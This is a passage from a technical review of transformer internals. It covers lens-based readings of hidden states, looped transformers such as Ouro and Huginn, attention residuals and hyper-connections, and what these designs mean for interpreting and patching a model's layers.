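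The workspace layers also differ in their roles. In one experiment, a sentence hinted at a country such as France, and the model was told either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the hinted country at 38 to 54% depth hardly affected the model's ability to name the country when told to, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when told not to. Removing the vector at 75 to 92% depth made the model less likely to name the country under either instruction. The model seems to use the early representation to avoid the word and the late one to say it.

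A calculation in Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same dependence on depth. As the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens's top word became 21 at about 71% depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers replaced the internal value of 21 at around 71% depth, the answer changed, but replacing it much earlier or later had no effect. Someone who treated a single layer of the workspace as the model's state would therefore find only one step of the calculation, and which step they found would depend on the layer.

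## Looped transformers and attention residuals: designs that change what a layer is

Nearly all the models discussed so far run each layer once, with its own weights, and pass a single running total from one layer to the next. Looped transformers instead run the same layers several times, while attention residuals and hyper-connections replace the single running total. Each design changes what "the hidden state at layer l" refers to, so whether a model has one internal state or many depends partly on its architecture.

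### Running the same layers again

Back-patching can correct a wrong answer by feeding a hidden state back through lower layers. A *looped transformer* has a similar process built in: it runs a set of layers repeatedly, feeding the output of each pass into the next. Because every pass uses the same weights, one might expect the passes to share a single continuous state.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, with an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B.

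| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion | 27 billion |
| Layers with their own weights | 48 | 8 | 64 |
| What repeats | All 48 layers, 4 times | The middle 4 layers, 16 times in this study | Nothing |
| Layers run in one pass | 192 | 68 | 64 |
| Where training requires a readable prediction | At the end of every loop | At the end of the model | At the end of the model |

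Huginn's first two and last two layers run once, and users can choose how many times the four-layer core between them repeats. Each repetition also receives the first two layers' output. Ouro has no such path, so its later loops receive only the previous loop's output.

Wang and Reid applied the Jacobian lens and its average slopes to looped models by counting each run of a layer separately, so layer 10 of Ouro's third loop becomes number 106 of 192 (2 × 48 + 10). A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops, so they fitted a separate lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop. They did the same for Huginn's repetitions.

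### Ouro rebuilds a concept in each loop

The main test used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of Ouro's first loop, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". From the second loop through the fourth, it showed "Italy", which isn't in the prompt.

Wang and Reid tested whether the later "Italy" came directly from the earlier one by multiplying a loop 2 hidden state by the average slopes from that state to loop 3, then looking for "Italy" in the result.

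| Starting point | End point | Layers apart | Cosine between predicted and actual vectors | Is "Italy" still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers | A later layer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop | End of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 | Middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Distance alone can't explain why "Italy" disappeared between loops. Qwen's map covered a similar number of layers and kept "Italy", even though it predicted the later vector less accurately overall.

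Wang and Reid's explanation is that training makes Ouro turn its conclusions into something close to a next-token prediction at the end of every loop, and the next loop has to turn that back into concepts. The logit lens supports this. Its top token matched the next token Ouro wrote only 1 to 7% of the time in the middle of a loop, but 64 to 71% of the time at the end. Ouro's hidden states therefore seem to move into the unembedding's coordinates and out again several times in a single pass.

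They also swapped a concept the model needed for its answer, as in the earlier experiment with spiders and ants. Swapping it in loops 2, 3 and 4 changed the answer as intended in 38% of trials, close to Qwen's 42%. Swapping it in loop 2 alone worked in only 21%. When the loop 2 swap failed, the new answer typically reached seventh place at the end of that loop and then fell to 44th, while the original answer returned to first place. This is good evidence that later loops can undo a change. Swapping in loop 4 alone worked in only 25% of trials, although no later loop could undo it. By then the original answer was in first place and hard to displace.

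Information about the concept must cross the boundary between loops in some form that the average linear map misses, because loop 3 can compute "Italy" only from what loop 2 passed on. Wang and Reid's claim that the boundary destroys the concept is therefore too strong if it means that the information is gone. Another of their experiments also suggests that the information survives. Removing a single concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing the ten lens directions that best reconstructed each hidden state left only 6 correct. Removing ten random token directions did little harm. Later loops evidently rely on what loop 2 computed and can replace only a small missing part of it.

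Harder questions seemed to need more loops. For a question about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" ranked first by the end of loop 1, while the answer to 47 + 38 didn't settle until loop 4. Csordás and colleagues found no such tendency in ordinary transformers. A handful of prompts is too few to establish this for looped transformers, but it is what one would hope for from a model that can reuse its layers.

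### Huginn recomputes a concept to keep it

Wang and Reid gave Huginn a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi. A lens aimed at the end of the fourth repetition showed "Tokyo" ranked first at repetitions 2 and 3. Lenses aimed at the eighth, twelfth and sixteenth showed it at repetitions 7, 10 to 11 and 14 to 15, respectively. Each lens worked only within about two repetitions of its target, but together they showed that "Tokyo" was present through most of the process.

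Huginn passes its hidden states directly from one repetition to the next, so they look like a memory. Wang and Reid tested this by no longer feeding the input back in from repetition 8 onwards. The median rank of the correct answer fell from 11 at repetition 7 to 2,749 at repetition 8, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

The cut may have broken the core, which always received the input during training. A second experiment avoided this problem by replacing the input with that of another prompt that differed by one word. Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began at repetition 12, and the old answer faded within about two repetitions. The 30 configurations came from only three pairs of prompts, but the two experiments together suggest that Huginn keeps recomputing the concept from the input.

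Interventions had the same short range. Swapping a concept only near the end of the last repetition worked exactly as well as swapping it both there and near the ends of two earlier lens windows. Swapping it only in the second-to-last window changed just 3% of answers.

The two models also differed in which concepts they could report. In one test, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model had already worked out and was about to say. The replacement appeared among Huginn's top five words in 124 of 126 trials, or 98%, compared with 80% for Ouro. In the other test, they added a concept unrelated to the model's current computation and asked the model to report it. None of 97 concepts reached Huginn's top 100 words at any strength, while Ouro ranked the added concept first 31% of the time.

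The first test redirects a process already under way, whereas the second requires the model to put into words something it would not otherwise have said. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success in the second test to being trained to make a readable prediction after every loop. That is plausible, and model size doesn't seem to explain the result, since the much larger Qwen also failed. But they tested only one model of each kind, and the three also differ in training data and architecture.

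### What shared weights guarantee

In Huginn, the average map from a given point to the end of repetition 8 was almost identical to the map from the corresponding point to the end of repetition 12, with a cosine of 0.9991. Shifting one of them by a single repetition reduced the cosine to 0.43. The shared weights alone don't ensure such a close match, because the slopes also depend on the hidden states, so this is good evidence that Huginn uses the same coordinates at the same point in each repetition. In Ouro, the corresponding maps were less similar, with an average cosine of 0.885.

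The same layer can still have different roles in different loops. When Wang and Reid measured slopes all the way to Ouro's final output, the slopes for two runs of the same layer were no more alike than those for any two layers (0.68 against 0.71). A layer's contribution to the answer depends on how much computation remains, even when its weights never change.

### A weighted mixture in place of the running total

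An ordinary transformer adds every layer's output to the running total at full strength. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave each layer its own weighted mixture of the earlier outputs instead. They count attention and the MLP as separate layers. With v(0) for the embedding and v(i) for the output of layer i, layer l receives

h(l) = α(0) · v(0) + α(1) · v(1) + … + α(l−1) · v(l−1)

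α(i) = exp(w(l) · Norm(v(i))) / (sum of exp(w(l) · Norm(v(j))) over all earlier outputs j)

The vector w(l) is fixed after training, but the outputs vary from token to token, so the weights do too. The weights always add up to one. The calculation is the same as in self-attention, except that it compares layers at one position instead of positions at one layer.

Suppose the embedding is (1, 0) and three layers output (0, 2), (0, −2) and (1, 1). Layer 3 has w = (0, 1), while layer 2 and the final readout have w = (0, 0), which gives every output equal weight. For layer 3, normalising the three earlier vectors gives (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). Their scores are 0, 1.41 and −1.41, which become weights of 0.187, 0.768 and 0.045. The table keeps the layer outputs fixed to make the comparison easier, although real layers would respond to the changed inputs.

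| | Newest vector available | Ordinary sum | Weights | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Input to layer 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| Input to layer 3 | (0, −2) | (1, 0) | 0.187, 0.768, 0.045 | (0.19, 1.45) |
| Final vector | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.25 each | (0.5, 0.25) |

If layer 2 cancels layer 1's output, the ordinary residual sum carries no trace of it to layer 3. With attention residuals, layer 3 can still get most of its input from layer 1. A layer can give an earlier output a low weight, but it can't erase that output for later layers.

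The layers' outputs still need shared coordinates. Several later layers read the same output, always added to others, so a model couldn't rotate one layer's output without changing the rest. Elhage and colleagues' argument for shared coordinates therefore still applies, even though there is no longer a running total.

The mixtures also tend to grow less. In an ordinary transformer, the running total grows with depth, so later layers need larger outputs to have much effect on it. The Kimi Team saw this growth in their comparison model, while outputs in the version with attention residuals stayed within a limited range.

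### Blocks of layers

The full method has to keep every layer's output until the token has passed through the whole model. When several processors share the layers of a large model, they have to send all those vectors to one another, which is a lot of data. The Kimi Team therefore also designed a block version. Within a block of layers, outputs add up as usual. Each layer mixes the embedding, the totals of all finished blocks and the total so far in its own block.

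The largest test model has 54 layers by the paper's count. The full method would store 55 vectors per token, including the embedding, but grouping the layers into blocks of six reduces this to ten. Even so, eight block totals for a prompt of 128,000 tokens take up 15 GB. Splitting the prompt across processors reduces this to about 1.9 GB each, and processing it in pieces of 16,000 tokens brings it below 0.3 GB. Unlike the KV cache, this memory is temporary, because each token mixes only its own outputs from earlier layers, so later tokens don't use them.

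### Results and later variants

Both versions predicted text better than ordinary transformers at five sizes, from 194 to 528 million active parameters. The team estimated that an ordinary transformer would need 1.25 times as much computation to match the block version. They then trained two models with 48 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with ordinary residual connections and one with the block version. The block version did at least as well on all 15 tests. Most gains were small, such as 73.5 to 74.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4%. The block version took less than 4% longer to train and less than 2% longer to generate text.

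On average, each layer gave the most weight to the output just before it. The embedding kept some weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention, and a few layers drew heavily on much earlier outputs. Access to distant layers seems to matter, since limiting each layer to the embedding and the last eight outputs removed nearly all the benefit. The loss was 1.764 with this limit, compared with 1.737 for the full method and 1.766 for ordinary connections.

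Attention residuals also favoured deeper models. With computation and active parameters fixed, the best ratio of width to number of transformer layers was about 60 for ordinary models and about 45 with attention residuals. The unused depth that Csordás and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the running total.

Attempts to reproduce the improvement have had mixed results. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that their version of attention residuals helped a model with 220 million parameters but did worse than ordinary connections at 1 billion and 7.6 billion. However, they mixed running totals from different depths, whereas the original formula mixes individual outputs. Neighbouring totals are very similar, so the choice of weights made little difference. The variant they propose keeps the running total and adds a mixture of individual outputs or block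 changes to it, and it beat ordinary connections at every size they tried.

The same researchers later used individual outputs without a running total. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026), the original method beat ordinary residual connections at 100 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters. On a second collection of text, it did worse than they did at 1 billion parameters, but those models started training with random values for w, and the Kimi Team had warned that w must start at zero.

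Luo and colleagues also divided each vector into slices and gave each slice its own weights, so the first eighth of a layer's input might come mainly from layer 3 and the next eighth from layer 20. Four or eight slices worked best. The Kimi Team had found that separate weights made predictions worse, but they used 16 slices, which was also too many in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

Calculating the mixing weights may require much less information than a layer's output contains. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* calculated them from only the last 128 of each vector's 1,024 numbers, while still mixing the whole vectors, and got better predictions than the original method.

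### Released models

*Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that uses attention residuals. Its 93 layers, by the usual count, are grouped into eight blocks, and each layer selects from at most nine vectors. Moonshot released the model's weights in July 2026 and those of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes changes to 24 of the successor's attention layers but mentions none to its residual connections, so K3.1 Pro probably uses attention residuals too.

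The Russian company Yandex also used the method in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch and released under an open licence. The 48-billion-parameter experiment used the architecture of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, but the released Kimi Linear model has ordinary residual connections, as Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals*.

### Several streams side by side

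*Hyper-connections* keep a running state but make it wider. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write the parallel streams as the columns of a matrix X. Each layer then works as follows:

layer input = X · p

new X = X · M + (layer output) · qᵀ

Here p sets how much each stream contributes to the layer's input, q sets how much of the layer's output goes into each stream, and M mixes the streams. The model computes all three from the current X. For example, suppose the streams are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and p gives each a weight of one half. The layer then receives (0.5, 1). Suppose it outputs (1, 1), q sends this only to the first stream, and M leaves the streams unmixed. The new streams are (2, 1) and (0, 2), so the second stream is unchanged.

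A more stable version, called mHC, requires each row and column of M to add up to approximately one. Mixing then moves content between streams but leaves their total nearly unchanged. The total is therefore close to an ordinary running total of layer outputs, except that the model can vary how much each layer's output counts. A probe fitted to one stream could still fail a few layers later if M has moved the information to another stream, even though the total still contains it.

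DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash both use mHC, the latter with four streams, according to Raschka. In the Kimi Team's smaller experiments, mHC and block attention residuals predicted text about equally well. González-Martínez and colleagues kept an ordinary residual stream and added a separate fixed-size memory from which each layer can retrieve earlier outputs. Their design predicted text better than either mHC or block attention residuals.

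### Which vector to read or replace

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. The newer designs often separate the vector a layer receives from the one it passes on.

| Design | What layer l receives | What the layers above need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The running total | The running total |
| Ouro | The running total in the current loop | The running total and the number of loops left |
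| Huginn's core | The running total, combined with a copy of the input at the start of each repetition | The running total, the copy of the input and the number of repetitions left |
| Full attention residuals | A mixture made for that layer | The embedding and every earlier output |
| Block attention residuals | A mixture made for that layer | The embedding, the finished blocks' totals and the current block's total |
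| Hyper-connections | A mixture of the streams | All the streams |

The Kimi Team analysed which earlier outputs each layer used, but not what could be decoded from them. Anyone applying a lens to such a model has to decide which vector to read. Suppose the unembedding in the three-layer example scores token A along (1, 0) and token B along (0, 1). Leaving normalisation aside, the input to layer 3 is (0.19, 1.45), which favours B. But applying the final readout's equal weights to the three vectors available after layer 2 gives (0.33, 0), which favours A. Both are reasonable versions of the logit lens, and in an ordinary transformer they would be the same.

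The Jacobian lens requires a similar choice. With full attention residuals, the model doesn't pass on the mixture that a layer receives, so changing the mixture affects later layers only through that layer's output. Slopes measured from the mixture would therefore describe the influence of one layer, whereas in an ordinary transformer they also include the direct effect of everything already in the running total. One could instead measure slopes from the stored outputs, but each output would need its own lens.

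Patching would also give different results. Qasim and colleagues confirmed that in an ordinary model, replacing all the hidden states at one layer with those from another prompt reproduces that prompt's prediction. In a model with full attention residuals, replacing every input to one layer would generally not do this, because the layers above could still read the original outputs from below. One would have to replace the embeddings and all the earlier outputs as well.
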